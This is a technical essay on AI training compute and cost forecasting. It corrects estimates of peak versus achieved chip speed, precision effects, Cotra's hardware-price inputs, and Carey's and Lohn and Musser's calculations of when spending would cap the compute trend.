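The same data centre could match Grok 4's run in about ten days, so larger runs are possible, and companies may already have done some without disclosing them. But companies also need their chips for other work. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a researcher at Epoch AI estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the time and needed many of them to serve its users and run experiments.

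OpenAI had only cautioned against assuming that the 3.4-month doubling would end soon, and had warned that past trends could not show how long it would last. Lyzhov's figures still count against OpenAI's suggestion that the trend could continue for several more years, because the largest known training run was already far below the trend line within three years.

Lyzhov was right about the trend line, but the near-halt in the growth of the largest runs was temporary. Epoch AI puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is almost 70 times GPT-3's compute, or about six doublings in less than three years.

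## Peak speed, achieved speed and numeric precision in cost estimates

An analyst can estimate the cost of a training run from OpenAI's operation counts and AI Impacts' prices, but the two sources measure computation differently. OpenAI counted the operations that chips actually performed, whatever their precision, while AI Impacts divided prices by peak speed at a stated precision. If the analyst doesn't correct for both differences, the estimate can be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

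Cotra needed similar corrections to set the starting level of hardware prices in the biological anchors report. The 2020 draft assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025. In 2022 Cotra raised this to 3.8 × 10^18 to allow for a better chip, lower prices for large buyers and higher utilization.

### Calculating peak speed

A chip's peak speed is

number of arithmetic units × operations per unit per clock cycle × clock cycles per second.

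AI Impacts gives the example of Nvidia's K40, which has 960 units for double-precision arithmetic. Each can finish one fused multiply-add per cycle, which counts as two operations, and the chip runs at 745 million cycles per second:

960 × 2 × 745 × 10^6 = 1.43 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 1.43 teraflop/s.

A chip has a different peak speed for each kind of arithmetic. The K40 has 2,880 units for single precision, which give it a peak of 4.3 teraflop/s, three times its double-precision peak. OpenAI used 4.2 teraflop/s for this chip in its estimate for Neural Architecture Search.

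The V100, the Nvidia chip behind Cotra's 2020 figure, has 5,120 single-precision units and 640 Tensor Cores, and runs at up to 1.53 billion cycles per second. At 64 multiply-adds per cycle for each Tensor Core, the two peaks are

single precision: 5,120 × 2 × 1.53 × 10^9 = 15.7 teraflop/s,

half precision on Tensor Cores: 640 × 64 × 2 × 1.53 × 10^9 = 125 teraflop/s.

Tensor Cores reach this speed only on matrix multiplications. Since 2020, Nvidia's Tensor Cores have also been able to skip some calculations when at least two of every four numbers in a matrix are zero, and data sheets often list the resulting doubled speed. Ordinary training does not produce matrices with this pattern, so the speed without skipping is the right one for a cost estimate.

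### Why training runs are slower

A chip's arithmetic units often wait for data from memory. A V100's memory can deliver about 900 gigabytes per second, so the chip has to perform about 139 operations on each byte it fetches to keep its Tensor Cores busy.

Large matrix multiplications can meet this requirement because they use each number many times. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about 2*n*³ operations. With two bytes per number, reading both matrices and writing the result moves 6*n*² bytes, so the chip does about *n*/3 operations per byte. This is enough if *n* is at least about 420. Adding two long lists of numbers takes only one operation for every six bytes moved, so the V100 can do it at only 0.15 teraflop/s, about 0.1% of its Tensor Core peak. Training a neural network involves both kinds of work.

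Memory bandwidth has become more of a constraint. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth took more than three years to double. The number of operations a chip must perform per byte of memory traffic to reach its peak speed has therefore doubled about every two and a half years. Larger matrices and better software can offset this, but a new chip will not necessarily reach the same share of its peak speed as an older one.

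Chips that train a model together have to communicate. In data parallelism, they have to combine their results before each update. If the model is too large for one chip, they also have to exchange intermediate results during each step. Some of this communication can happen while the chips calculate, but they have to wait for the rest.

Chips can also be idle while they wait for other chips. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds some of the network's layers and passes its results to the next group. The last group is idle until the first results reach it, and the first group waits at the end. With 8 groups and a batch divided into 32 parts, each group is idle for 7 of every 39 time slots, or 18% of the time. Dividing the batch into more parts reduces the waiting, but chips run less efficiently on very small parts.

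Hardware failures cause further delays. Meta reported 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest language model of 2024, although more than 90% of the time still went to useful training. Developers usually measure utilization while a run is making progress, so a cost estimate has to account for the lost time separately.

### Matching operations to prices

With an hourly price for the chip, the cost of a run is

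hourly price × operations performed ÷ (3,600 × peak speed × utilization).

A cost estimate should use the peak speed for the numeric precision of the run. It should also account for utilization, or the run will look too cheap. OpenAI estimated the training compute for Xception at 5.0 petaflop/s-days, or about 4.4 × 10^20 operations, from 60 GPUs that ran for 30 days (43,200 GPU-hours) at 33% utilization. At the GPUs' peak speed of 8.5 teraflop/s, the same operations would take only 14,300 GPU-hours. An analyst who divided OpenAI's total by peak performance per dollar would get a third of the true cost.

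Assuming the wrong numeric precision can cause larger errors. The table shows how much computation a V100 provides at $1 an hour and the resulting cost of a run with 10^21 operations.

| Arithmetic on a V100 | Speed | FLOP per dollar | Cost of 10^21 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half precision on Tensor Cores, peak | 125 teraflop/s | 4.5 × 10^17 | $2,200 |
| Half precision on Tensor Cores, one-third utilization | 42 teraflop/s | 1.5 × 10^17 | $6,700 |
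| Single precision, peak | 15.7 teraflop/s | 5.7 × 10^16 | $17,700 |
| Single precision, one-third utilization | 5.2 teraflop/s | 1.9 × 10^16 | $53,000 |

If the developer trained in single precision, and the analyst used the Tensor Core peak and ignored utilization, the cost estimate would be 24 times too low. For a run on Tensor Cores, using the single-precision peak would make the estimate eight times too high, but ignoring utilization would partly offset this by making it three times too low, so the estimate would be 2.7 times too high.

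The table uses the same utilization for both kinds of arithmetic, which probably exaggerates the advantage of Tensor Cores. A V100 needs about 139 operations per byte to keep its Tensor Cores fully used but only about 17 in single precision, so it can get closer to its single-precision peak. AI Impacts quoted a January 2020 blog post by Grigory Sapunov, who said he knew of nobody who had come close to the Tensor Core peak on a real task.

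AI Impacts labelled its prices clearly enough to avoid some of these mistakes. Its 2017 table of hardware prices, on the AI Impacts wiki, has a column that separates theoretical from measured performance. The table lists GPUs at $0.03 to $0.30 per GFLOPS of theoretical single-precision speed, with a note that $0.03 is an underestimate. It lists Amazon's cloud service at $158 per GFLOPS, measured with the Geekbench benchmark and based on only a shallow investigation. Utilization alone cannot explain a gap of more than 500-fold, so a reader could not use the table to convert peak speed into achieved speed.

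The choice of chip also affects the cost. At a purchase price of $10,000, a V100 cost $0.64 per GFLOPS in single precision, about 21 times the $0.03 that AI Impacts found for the cheapest GPUs. Counting its Tensor Cores reduces the V100's cost to $0.08 per GFLOPS. Laboratories still had reasons to pay more for data-centre chips, including larger memories and faster connections between chips, which peak speed per dollar does not measure.

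### Renting and buying

AI Impacts' 2020 study left out cloud rental and the cost of running a GPU. The brain computation report from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gives a V100's price as about $10,000, with a later listing at $8,799. A price of $10,000 works out to $0.38 an hour over three years of continuous use (26,280 hours), or $0.23 over five years.

The full cost is higher. If networking adds 23% to the price of the chip, the chip is in use 80% of the time for three years, and electricity and cooling cost 6 cents an hour, then each hour of use costs about $0.65, excluding staff and the rest of the server. At one-third utilization, a dollar buys 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP on Tensor Cores, about 50% more than at a rental price of $1 an hour.

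The cloud prices that Heim suggested as a proxy in *Transformative AI and Compute* are less accurate for the largest developers, which usually own their chips or negotiate private rental agreements. For models that were among the ten most compute-intensive of their time, cost estimates based on cloud prices are on average about twice as high as those based on depreciated hardware.

"The rental price" is also ambiguous. Amazon's on-demand price for a V100 was about $3 an hour in 2020, three times Cotra's figure of $1. Her figure therefore reflected a long commitment, a cheaper provider or some other discount. At $3 an hour and one-third utilization, a dollar bought 5 × 10^16 FLOP.

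These assumptions also explain why cost estimates for the same model differ. Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP on V100s. At $1 an hour and one-third utilization, this would have cost $2.1 million. A commonly cited figure of $4.6 million corresponds to $1.50 an hour and 28 teraflop/s, or 22% of the Tensor Core peak.

Such differences matter in forecasting because the cost of a training run is better evidence of willingness to spend than its compute is, as Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* points out. An error in FLOP per dollar leads to an equally large error in estimated spending.

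### Cotra's starting level

Cotra estimated in 2020 that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP, assuming a V100 at about $1 an hour and roughly one-third utilization. The table above gives 1.5 × 10^17 for the same assumptions, and rounding probably explains most of the difference. Coefficient Giving's brain report rounds the V100's speed to 10^14 FLOP/s, and at that speed a dollar buys 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP.

Cotra then assumed that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years. Five years allow two doublings, so the 2025 value was

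10^17 × 2² = 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar.

The one-third utilization matches OpenAI's usual assumption for GPUs, but the two figures may not be independent. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) names Amodei, who co-wrote OpenAI's post, as one of two technical advisers.

The assumed utilization of one-third was too high for the largest training run of the time. Google later calculated that GPT-3 had achieved 21% of its V100s' peak speed. At $1 per GPU-hour, that gives 9.6 × 10^16 FLOP per dollar. This is almost exactly Cotra's rounded figure, because the rounding happened to offset the error in utilization.

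### The 2022 revision

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compares Cotra's inputs with predictions from a forecasting tournament and quotes Cotra's three reasons for raising the starting level. The first is that Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, was two to three times as powerful per dollar as the V100. The second is that big companies paid two to three times less than Cotra had assumed, and the third is that utilization had improved from about a third to perhaps 50%.

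| Correction | Range | Value Cotra used |
|---|---|---|
| A100 instead of V100 | 2–3 | 2.5 |
| Lower prices for big companies | 2–3 | 2.5 |
| Utilization of one-half instead of one-third | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| All three multiplied | 6–13.5 | 9.4 |

Multiplying 4 × 10^17 by 9.4 gives 3.75 × 10^18, which Cotra rounded to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar for 2025. The ranges in the table imply values from 2.4 × 10^18 to 5.4 × 10^18. Cotra treated the change as a one-time adjustment and left the growth rate unchanged. At that rate, a 9.4-fold increase equals eight years of falling prices.

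The A100 correction fixed a mistake. Cotra explained that the V100 was already being replaced in 2020 and that its price better represented 2018 or 2019. At Cotra's growth rate, a lag of one or two years explains an increase of only 1.3 to 1.7 times, so the A100 must also have been better than the trend. Cotra had already cited the A100 in 2020 as a reason to expect faster growth, so the original forecast based its growth rate partly on the A100 but its starting level on the V100.

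However, a gain of 2.5 times per dollar is probably too high. The A100's half-precision peak is 312 teraflop/s, 2.5 times the V100's, but the gain per dollar is that large only if the two chips cost the same per hour. If the A100 cost 50% more per hour, the gain would be about 1.7 times.

The discount for big companies is also uncertain. Cotra's range of two to three times implies a price of $0.33 to $0.50 an hour for a V100. A company that owned its chips and kept them busy could get close to this, since the purchase price alone came to $0.38 an hour over three years. With the other costs included, $0.65 an hour is more realistic, a discount of only about 1.5 times. The twofold gap between cloud-based and hardware-based costs supports the lower end of Cotra's range.

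Checking the revised estimate as a whole is more informative than judging each factor separately. The revision implies about 9.4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020. An A100 at 50% utilization performs 5.6 × 10^17 operations an hour, so matching that estimate would require a cost of $0.60 an hour. That is plausible for a company that bought A100s at a good price and used them most of the time, but too low for one that rented them by the hour. The revised figure is therefore best read as an estimate for the largest and most efficient developers, which are also the most likely to carry out the largest training run.

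### Utilization in later training runs

The evidence available in 2022 supported Cotra's figure of about 50%. Google reported that it trained its language model PaLM on 6,144 TPUs at 46% of their peak speed, or 58% when it counted every operation the chips performed.

These figures differ because training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them during the backward pass. If it repeats the whole forward pass, the chips do the equivalent of four forward passes instead of the usual three. A run that achieves 40% utilization on the necessary operations then runs the chips at 53% of peak. OpenAI's two methods can give different results for the same reason. Counting operations from a network's design leaves out the repeated work, while an estimate from GPU time includes it if the assumed utilization counts it.

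The table below counts only necessary operations. Meta published the utilization for Llama 3.1 405B. The other figures for 2024 and 2025 are calculated from the speeds or GPU-hours that developers reported. The figure for Llama 4 Behemoth is based on the assumption that Meta used H100s.

| Model | Year | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 21% | – |
| PaLM | 2022 | 46% | – |
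| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 38–43% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 35% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 2025 | 39% | 20% |

Utilization at 16 bits has not risen steadily since PaLM. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on up to 16,384 GPUs, and its lowest utilization, 38%, came from the stage of training with very long texts. Developers have used both more and faster chips, which makes it harder to keep every unit busy. If Cotra had assumed 40% utilization instead of 50%, the utilization correction would have been 1.2 instead of 1.5 and the revised starting level would have been 3.0 × 10^18, a small change compared with the uncertainty about prices.

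The list is short and may not be representative, because developers are more likely to publish a good result than a poor one.

### Eight-bit training and the definition of a FLOP

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did most of the matrix multiplications for DeepSeek-V3 with 8-bit numbers. Its pre-training run used about 3.3 × 10^24 operations and 2.66 million GPU-hours, an average of 343 teraflop/s per GPU. The GPUs' peak was about 990 teraflop/s at 16 bits and 1,980 at 8 bits, so utilization was 35% of the 16-bit peak or 17% of the 8-bit peak. A cost estimate can use either percentage, as long as it uses the peak for the same precision. Combining the 8-bit peak with a typical 16-bit utilization of 40% would underestimate the run's cost by more than half.

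Halving the number of bits speeds up training by less than it raises peak speed, because some calculations still need more bits to keep training stable. If 80% of the time goes to work that runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, the total time falls to 60% of what it was, which makes training 1.67 times as fast. Memory, communication and idle time reduce the gain further, unless the smaller numbers also reduce the amount of data moved.

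In the 2020 report, Cotra expected specialised chips to provide a one-time improvement of about six times, with a factor of 2 from lower-precision (8-bit) arithmetic and a factor of 3 from cheaper communication. Cotra estimated that communication made up 70–80% of the cost of a GPU. Cutting that to the cost of arithmetic would make the chip only 1.7 to 2.5 times cheaper, so the factor of 3 required a larger reduction. The three corrections of 2022 did not include 8-bit arithmetic.

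Under OpenAI's rule, an 8-bit operation counts as one FLOP, the same as a 32-bit operation. Moving a run from 16 to 8 bits leaves its training compute unchanged and increases the FLOP a dollar buys. If the analyst multiplies operations by the number of bits, as Epoch AI did in its newest price series, the same change halves the run's compute, and the price per unit of compute stays about the same if the chip is twice as fast at 8 bits. A cost estimate can use either definition, but the compute total and the price per unit have to use the same one.

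OpenAI's rule is simpler and fits how researchers calculate compute from a network's size, but part of the apparent progress under it comes from using less precise operations. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise "Huang's law", a popular account of rapid progress in Nvidia's chips, for comparing speeds at 16 bits with speeds at 4 bits. They found that this comparison nearly doubles the estimated rate of progress.

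The value of an 8-bit operation relative to a 16-bit one depends on the quality of the trained model. If training with 8-bit numbers takes 10% more operations to reach the same quality, doubling the number of operations per second makes training only about 1.8 times as fast. Nvidia reported in 2025 that it had trained a 12-billion-parameter model mostly with 4-bit numbers, and that the model closely matched an 8-bit version on benchmarks.

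Cotra's compute requirements don't specify a precision. For the neural network anchors, she starts from the size of a network and assumes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter in the simplest designs, which fits OpenAI's rule. Lower precision therefore enters the forecast as cheaper hardware. If a transformative model needed more operations at 8 bits than at 16, the requirement would also have to rise, which would reduce the savings from cheaper arithmetic.

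## Calculations of how long spending could sustain the trend

If training compute grows tenfold a year while hardware prices fall slowly, the largest training run soon costs more than anyone can pay. In July 2018 Carey calculated that OpenAI's trend would reach that point within 3.5 to 10 years. Carey made an algebra error that put the dates a few months too late, but correcting it does not change the conclusion. Spending did not reach that point in the time calculated because compute grew more slowly than OpenAI's trend.

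### Carey's calculation

The calculation starts from the cost of the largest experiment in 2018, assumes that this cost grows at a constant rate, and gives the date when it would pass a spending ceiling. Carey put the starting cost, that of AlphaGo Zero, at $10 million. The ceilings were $20 billion for a company and $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, for the US government.

Carey used the 3.5-month doubling time for compute from OpenAI's original post, which is equivalent to tenfold growth every 11.6 months (3.5 / 0.301), or 0.97 years. For hardware, he used two figures from AI Impacts, in which performance per dollar grows tenfold every 4 years (the quarter-century trend) or every 12 years (recent GPUs).

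The growth rate of cost is the growth rate of compute minus that of performance per dollar. In orders of magnitude per year, this is

with slow hardware progress: 1 ÷ 0.97 − 1 ÷ 12 = 0.95,

with fast hardware progress: 1 ÷ 0.97 − 1 ÷ 4 = 0.78.

The cost of the largest experiment therefore rises tenfold every 1.05 or 1.28 years.

Carey got 1.13 and 1.39 years for a tenfold rise in cost. In a footnote, he subtracted two rates, 1/12 and 1/4, from a time, 0.97 years, and then took the reciprocal. The mistake had little effect only because 0.97 is close to its own reciprocal. If compute had doubled every six months, it would have taken 1.66 years to grow tenfold. With slow hardware progress, Carey's formula would then have given 0.63 years for a tenfold rise in cost, so cost would have grown much faster than compute even though hardware was getting cheaper.

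Going from $10 million to $20 billion is an increase of 3.3 orders of magnitude, and going to $200 billion is an increase of 4.3. The ranges in the table run from slow to fast hardware progress.

| Limit | Carey's result | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|
| Company, $20 billion | 3.7–4.6 years | 3.5–4.2 years |
| US government, $200 billion | 4.9–6.0 years | 4.5–5.5 years |
| Extra time if new hardware is 1,000 times cheaper | 3.4–4.2 years | 3.2–3.8 years |
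| US government with the cheaper hardware | 8.2–10.2 years | 7.7–9.3 years |

The low end of Carey's range, 3.5 years, is rounded down from the company limit with slow hardware progress. The high end requires the US government to spend 1% of GDP on one experiment, hardware to improve at the old four-year rate, and a new kind of chip to make compute another 1,000 times cheaper. Cotra later allowed for a one-time gain of only about sixfold from specialised chips, which would extend the limit by about a year or less.

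The error also affects Carey's estimate of how large experiments could become. He calculated that compute would grow 7,025-fold before a company reached its spending ceiling. Since the budget would grow 2,000-fold, each dollar would have to buy 3.5 times as much compute after 3.7 years, but at the slow rate of hardware progress it would buy only about twice as much. The corrected growth is about 3,900-fold.

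Carey thought the trend could last much beyond a decade only if the economy grew at least tenfold a year. The corrected rates lower the required growth to six- to ninefold a year, which is no more plausible. He called all the limits upper bounds and noted that the trend could end sooner, for example if AI research turned out to be less economically useful than expected.

### The cost of AlphaGo Zero

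Carey's evidence for the $10 million included a statement by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, that the company trained AlphaGo Zero on hardware that cost up to $35 million and was shared with other projects. After allowing for this sharing and for costs such as electricity, Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero's compute cost $10–30 million.

The other evidence was the price of renting TPUs from Google. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimated that the smaller, three-day run would cost about $3 million, based on 6,380 TPUs at $6.50 an hour each. By the same method, the larger run would cost $35 million, because it produced 29 million practice games instead of 4.9 million and each move took about twice as much computation. Carey guessed that Google's internal costs were a tenth of the public price. That reduced the estimate to about $3 million for the larger run alone, or $3–10 million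 including earlier experiments.

The rental price may have been four times too high. AI Impacts' *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units* lists $6.50 an hour as the price of a "Cloud TPU" with four chips and a peak speed of 180 teraflop/s. If the 6,380 TPUs were single chips, renting them would have cost about $9 million. Carey's tenfold discount also looks too large, since later estimates for the biggest models put the cost of cloud rental at about twice that of owning the hardware. Both corrections together would give about $4.5 million, still close to Carey's figure for the final run.

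OpenAI's method gives a similar figure. On a Cloud TPU running at a third of its peak speed, 1,860 petaflop/s-days would take about 740,000 hours and cost $4.8 million at the public price.

The $10 million estimate is therefore probably too high for the final run, which is what OpenAI's trend measures. Starting from $3 million would delay every limit by seven or eight months. A tenfold error in the starting cost would move the limits by only 1.05 to 1.28 years, so the rough estimate was good enough for Carey's purpose.

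### The spending ceilings

In 2017, Amazon spent $22.6 billion on research and development and Google spent $16.6 billion, so a $20 billion experiment would take roughly the whole research budget of either company. *On AI and Compute*, a 2019 reply to Carey, argued that companies would be reluctant to take that much money from other research, so the trend could end earlier.

Carey based the government ceiling on the Manhattan Project, which cost $2 billion over three years, or nearly 1% of US GDP in 1945. That percentage compares three years of spending with one year of GDP. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* puts the project's peak spending at 0.4% of GDP. NASA's budget peaked at about 0.55% during the Apollo programme. A ceiling of 0.4% would be about $80 billion, which the trend would reach five or six months before reaching $200 billion.

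These limits depend little on the exact ceiling, for the same reason that they depend little on the starting cost. When costs grow tenfold in little more than a year, doubling the budget extends the trend by only about four months.

### OpenAI's expectation of several more years

Of the reasons OpenAI gave for expecting several more years of growth, only cheaper chips reduce the cost of a given amount of compute. Better parallel methods let a laboratory use more chips, but someone still has to pay for them. Companies could move chips from running models to training them, but those chips would then be unavailable for other work.

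OpenAI also argued that absolute limits were far away, because the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. The limit was distant in dollars, since AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, but at the corrected growth rates the cost of the largest experiment would rise from $10 million to $1 trillion in 5.3 to 6.4 years.

Greg Brockman went further than OpenAI's post when he testified to Congress on 26 June 2018, two weeks before Carey published his calculation. He cited the 3.5-month doubling and added, "we expect this to continue for the next five years" (hearing transcript, House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). He said this would require only proven hardware technologies, not breakthroughs such as quantum computing.

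Brockman compared the growth to a phone battery that used to last a day, now lasts 800 years, and in five more years would last 100 million years. Going from 800 years to 100 million is a 125,000-fold increase, which takes almost exactly five years at one doubling every 3.5 months. So he seems to have meant that growth would continue at that rate.

Carey's method, with the algebra corrected, implies that five more years of the trend would have brought the cost of an experiment to between $80 billion and $550 billion. Carey called the prediction bold, because companies would drop out before the five years were over and the government could keep up for at most another year. The correction makes the prediction look slightly worse, because with slow hardware progress even the government would reach its limit after four and a half years.

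The written version, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, is more cautious. In it, Brockman also expected the trend to continue and said OpenAI was tracking more than 45 start-ups building AI hardware. But his five-year claim was only that existing technology allowed "substantial increases in compute each year".

The spoken prediction was wrong. Doubling every 3.5 months for five years would have multiplied training compute by about 145,000, but GPT-4, released in March 2023, used only about 130 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. That increase is consistent with the written claim, which was about what the technology allowed.

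### Lohn and Musser's crossing dates

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser (2022), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), repeated the exercise in a report also titled *AI and Compute*. They extended OpenAI's trend line, which doubled every 3.4 months, and at first assumed the price of compute would stay constant. A petaflop/s-day cost about $450 at Google's rates for a TPU running at its advertised peak speed.

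On the day OpenAI released GPT-3, the trend line for training compute was at 20,000 petaflop/s-days, which would have cost $9.4 million. By the end of 2021, the line had passed one million petaflop/s-days, which would have cost more than $450 million. Lohn and Musser then compared the costs at later points on the line with those of large scientific projects.

| Comparison | Cost | Date when one training run would cost as much |
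|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme, scaled to current GDP | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | – | June 2026 |

The Apollo figure assumes that the programme took 2.2% of GDP a year, four times the share implied by NASA's peak budget. The 2.2% is probably a share of federal spending. Correcting this fourfold error removes two doublings, which would move the date about seven months earlier, to early 2024.

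Lohn and Musser's line passes Carey's $20 billion ceiling in mid-2023. This is later than the dates Carey gave for a company reaching its limit, even though Carey allowed for falling hardware prices and they did not. Much of the difference comes from the assumed cost of compute. Carey's $10 million for 1,860 petaflop/s-days works out to about $5,400 each, 12 times Lohn and Musser's price. They deliberately chose a low price to avoid exaggerating the problem. They thought real training runs could reach at most 30–50% of peak speed, and accounting for this would bring their dates forward by three to six months.

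Falling hardware prices made little difference to how long spending could sustain the trend. If compute per dollar doubled every four years, the cost of a training run would pass US GDP in November 2026 instead of June. If it doubled every two years, the date would be May 2027. The cost of keeping up with the trend was doubling more than three times a year, so a doubling of compute per dollar offset only a few months of growth.

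To support the assumption of constant prices, Lohn and Musser calculated that the A100 offered only 5% more single-precision speed per dollar than the V100 on Google's cloud. At the same hourly prices, the A100's peak half-precision speed per dollar was 2.1 times the V100's, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 in half precision. Using the half-precision figure would also move the dates by less than four months.

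### Chip supply and coordination

Lohn and Musser also asked when a single run would need more chips than existed. From Nvidia's sales, they estimated that about 35 million AI chips went into data centres each year. They assumed that each chip lasted three years and sustained 163 teraflop/s, a speed that Nvidia had measured on A100s. Three years of production, running for three years, could then perform

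105 million × 1.63 × 10^14 × 9.5 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^30 operations.

The trend line reaches this amount in December 2025, so the run would have had to start at the end of 2022 and use every AI chip in every data centre.

The estimate of 35 million is almost certainly too high, because Lohn and Musser used the data-centre share of Nvidia's revenue, 37%, as the share of its chips, although they knew that data-centre chips cost more than gaming ones. If the true number were ten times lower, the limit would come 11 months earlier.

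Lohn and Musser considered coordination between chips arguably the main obstacle to larger models. Splitting a model among more chips increases the traffic between them. The developers of Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter language model announced in 2021, had to spread each copy over 280 GPUs. They divided the layers among 35 servers and split each layer among eight GPUs. Some experts doubted that developers could spread transformers over many more chips than they already did. Lohn and Musser gave no date for this limit, which is harder to calculate than a budget because better software and faster connections can raise it.

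Lohn and Musser suspected that the slowdown had already begun. GPT-3 was below the trend line, and Megatron-Turing's developers had estimated that training a model with a trillion parameters would take 42,000 petaflop/s-days. Even if someone had released such a model in October 2021, it would have been about a year behind the trend. Lohn and Musser expected growth to slow rather than stop, and advised governments to invest in researchers' skills as well as in computing power.

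### Garfinkel's pessimistic reading

OpenAI presented the growth in compute as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems, but Garfinkel argued that the same data could point to slower progress.

The argument is that people could already see how much AI had improved, so OpenAI's data changed only their estimate of the compute behind the improvement. If they had underestimated the growth in compute, they had overestimated how much progress a given increase brings. For example, someone who assumed that compute followed Moore's law would have expected about 2.6 doublings between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, but OpenAI's data showed about 18. If compute explained all the progress, each doubling had contributed only about a seventh as much as this person thought.

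Garfinkel's next premise, for which he cited Carey, is that people had also overestimated how long the growth could last. He then accepted, for the sake of argument, OpenAI's view that compute was one of the main drivers of progress. It follows that progress should slow fairly soon, and that when it slows, AI will be less advanced than people had hoped. In the example, if compute went back to doubling every two years, progress from compute would fall to a seventh of its recent rate.

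Garfinkel considered this the default interpretation because people usually see rapidly rising research inputs as a bad sign. In drug development, for example, research spending has grown exponentially while the output of new drugs has stayed roughly steady. He allowed that AI might be different, but wanted a clear argument for why. He also pointed out that OpenAI's data cover only the best-funded projects. If progress depends more on the compute available to a typical good researcher, the data are weak evidence either way.

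The argument has less force for anyone who did not extrapolate from past progress. *On AI and Compute* treats capability as the product of compute and the quality of algorithms. If compute is higher than people thought, either their estimate of algorithm quality was too high or their estimate of capability was too low. *On AI and Compute* accepts that lowering the estimate of algorithm quality is probably the right default, but argues that nobody can measure capability precisely enough to rule out the other possibility. One commenter on the post argued that people who had extrapolated from visible progress without knowing about the growth in compute should now expect advanced AI later, but that forecasts based on a compute threshold are a separate matter.

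### Thresholds in compute

Garfinkel described three steps for using a threshold to support the optimistic reading. One would have to estimate the compute needed to match the brain, show that it would become available before growth hit its limits, and show that having it would be nearly enough. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make all three convincing.

Carey had made estimates for the first two. He assumed the brain computes at 10^18 FLOP/s, the median of the estimates AI Impacts had collected. Eighteen years at this speed comes to about 6.6 million petaflop/s-days, or 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, by his calculation. Starting from AlphaGo Zero, the trend would reach this in 3.4 years. With the corrected algebra, the experiment would cost $5–18 billion, just within the company ceiling.

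The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computation. AlphaGo Zero had already passed the threshold based on Moravec's figure, but the trend would end long before reaching the highest estimate, which is for a simulation that includes the brain's chemistry. Carey also considered that AI systems may need more experience than people. AlphaGo Zero played about 2.5 million games before it became superhuman, which would take a person nearly 300 years at an hour per game. The trend would take another 14 months to reach the compute needed to simulate a brain for that long. Simulating the evolution of nervous systems remained decades away even with rapid growth in spending.

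*On AI and Compute* favoured a lower threshold of 10^16 FLOP/s, arguing that the higher figures measure the computation needed to simulate a physical brain, not the useful computation a brain does. At that level, 18 years of computation would total about 10^25 FLOP, which would cost roughly $700 million in late 2019. The author expected that researchers would then still be waiting for better algorithms.

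The last step, from enough compute to human-level AI, is the weakest. Carey's 18-year comparison assumes an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person, with similar built-in knowledge and data. In the discussion of *On AI and Compute*, a commenter objected that counting only a human childhood leaves out most of the search that produced the brain's design. Machine learning researchers also have to search for good designs, so a fair comparison might include some of the computation done by evolution.

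In 2020 Danny Hernandez, who co-wrote OpenAI's analysis, answered the same question in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*. He called the data a modest reason to expect more progress, but agreed that progress would slow if compute had been driving it and the trend ended. For the optimistic side, he argued that more compute can bring sudden gains. He said the methods behind AlexNet had existed for 10 or 20 years before computers were fast enough for them. He also thought that human brains were mostly scaled-up chimpanzee brains, with perhaps four times the computing power, though he acknowledged that others disputed this. These examples show why there could be a threshold for sudden gains, but not how much compute it would take to reach it. Hernandez thought the answer depended heavily on what a person already believed.

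Better algorithms could reduce the slowdown that Garfinkel expected. Hernandez and Brown had found that about six years of progress cut the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy by a factor of 25. That equals 4.6 doublings of compute, compared with about 18 from larger training runs. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at that rate, about a fifth of the combined growth would remain. Lohn and Musser therefore thought algorithms would have to improve much faster to make up for lost growth in compute.

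### Why spending stayed below the ceilings

If the trend had continued from AlphaGo Zero's release at the corrected growth rates, the largest experiment would have cost between $1 billion and $3 billion by May 2020, when GPT-3 appeared. GPT-3's training run cost a few million dollars, so OpenAI's trend had ended well before spending reached any of the budgets that Carey considered.

If compute had kept growing tenfold a year, the cost would have become unaffordable at about the time Carey estimated. But in the larger samples, compute for notable models doubled only about every 5.7 months between 2012 and 2022. At that rate, with his other inputs unchanged, the cost rises tenfold every 1.8 to 2.6 years. Starting from July 2018, a company would reach $20 billion between mid-2024 and early 2027, and the government would reach $200 billion between 2026 and 2029.

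Even these dates are probably too early, because AlphaGo Zero was well above the trend for other systems. If a typical large training run at the time cost a tenth as much, spending would reach each limit 1.8 to 2.6 years later.

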